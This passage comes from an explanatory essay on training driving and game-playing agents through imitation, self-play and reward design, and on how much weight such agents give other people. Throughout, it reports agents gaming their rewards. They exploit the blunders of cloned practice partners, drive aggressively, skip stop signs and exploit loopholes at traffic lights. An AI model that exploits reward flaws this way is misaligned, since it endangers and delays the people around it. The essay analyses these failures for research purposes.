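If developers build the practice partner from recordings, it has the same gaps as the recordings. A model of Ben trained on the 1,000 meetings in which Ana slowed has no data on what he does when she doesn't. It may stop every time, only because of how the network extrapolates. If so, an agent that practices with it will learn to save five seconds at every meeting by driving on, and will do the same when it meets the real Ben. A copy of Ana would slow down as she does, but reinforcement learning favors whatever behavior earns reward, including behavior that exploits the model's mistakes.

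BRBot seems to have had a mild form of this problem. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that Diplodocus did better partly because clones make blunders that people rarely make, and an agent that practices against clones learns to rely on those blunders. GAMMA's partners are more varied, but they blend the styles in its data. If no recorded player ever faced a driver who kept going, a blended partner's response to one is still a guess. A multiplayer world model used as a simulator has the same limitation.

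Self-play partly solves this problem because the partner has its own reward. A simulated Ben who loses points in a crash will learn to stop for a car that doesn't slow, even if no log contains that behavior. An imitation penalty then makes him human-like in recorded situations, but elsewhere it pulls him toward a clone that is extrapolating. Lu and colleagues avoid this by applying the penalty only in recorded situations, which leaves the agent without human data to guide it in the others. Self-play also can't prepare the agent for a Ben who is looking at his phone if the simulated Ben always pays attention.

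Only tests with people can show whether the guesses were good. The Diplomacy and Overcooked agents passed such tests. The driving agents have so far been tested only with replayed recordings of people, rule-following vehicles and copies of themselves, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far their results carry over to real roads.

### How much others count

Imitation lets developers avoid deciding how much the agent should care about other people, because Ana's actions already reflect how she weighs Ben's time against her own. If developers use a reward instead, they have to make that decision, even if only by leaving Ben out of the reward.

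Most of the driving rewards leave out the effect on other drivers. The agents in the two projects by Cornelisse and her colleagues earn a point for arriving, and in the later project they lose one for crashing or leaving the road. They lose nothing for making someone else brake hard. Without the penalty for departing from the clone, the later agents finished their trips in an average of 38 steps, compared with 64 with it, and the researchers describe them as aggressive. Gigaflow's reward has many terms, but none for the delay a car causes others. Practice is unlikely to teach agents what the reward omits. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained drivers in a similar way and found that the drivers had no incentive to stop at stop signs and exploited loopholes in the reward at traffic lights.

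The pull toward the clone restores some consideration for other drivers, but how much depends on λ. In the narrow street, suppose Ben would always stop, so the agent can safely keep going and gain five points, one for each second saved. The clone keeps going 5% of the time. By the formula above, the agent does so 13% of the time if λ is 5 and 89% of the time if λ is 1. A developer who lowers λ to make the car more efficient therefore also makes it much less considerate, without ever setting a weight for Ben's interests.

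The alternative is to specify in the reward how much Ben's time counts. If keeping going saves the agent five seconds and costs Ben eight, and each of his seconds counts as w of the agent's, the agent should keep going only if w is below 0.625. In a team game with a shared score, w is 1 because everyone's points count equally. On the road, developers have to choose w themselves or estimate it from recordings, where a driver who slows to avoid a crash can look the same as one who slows out of kindness.
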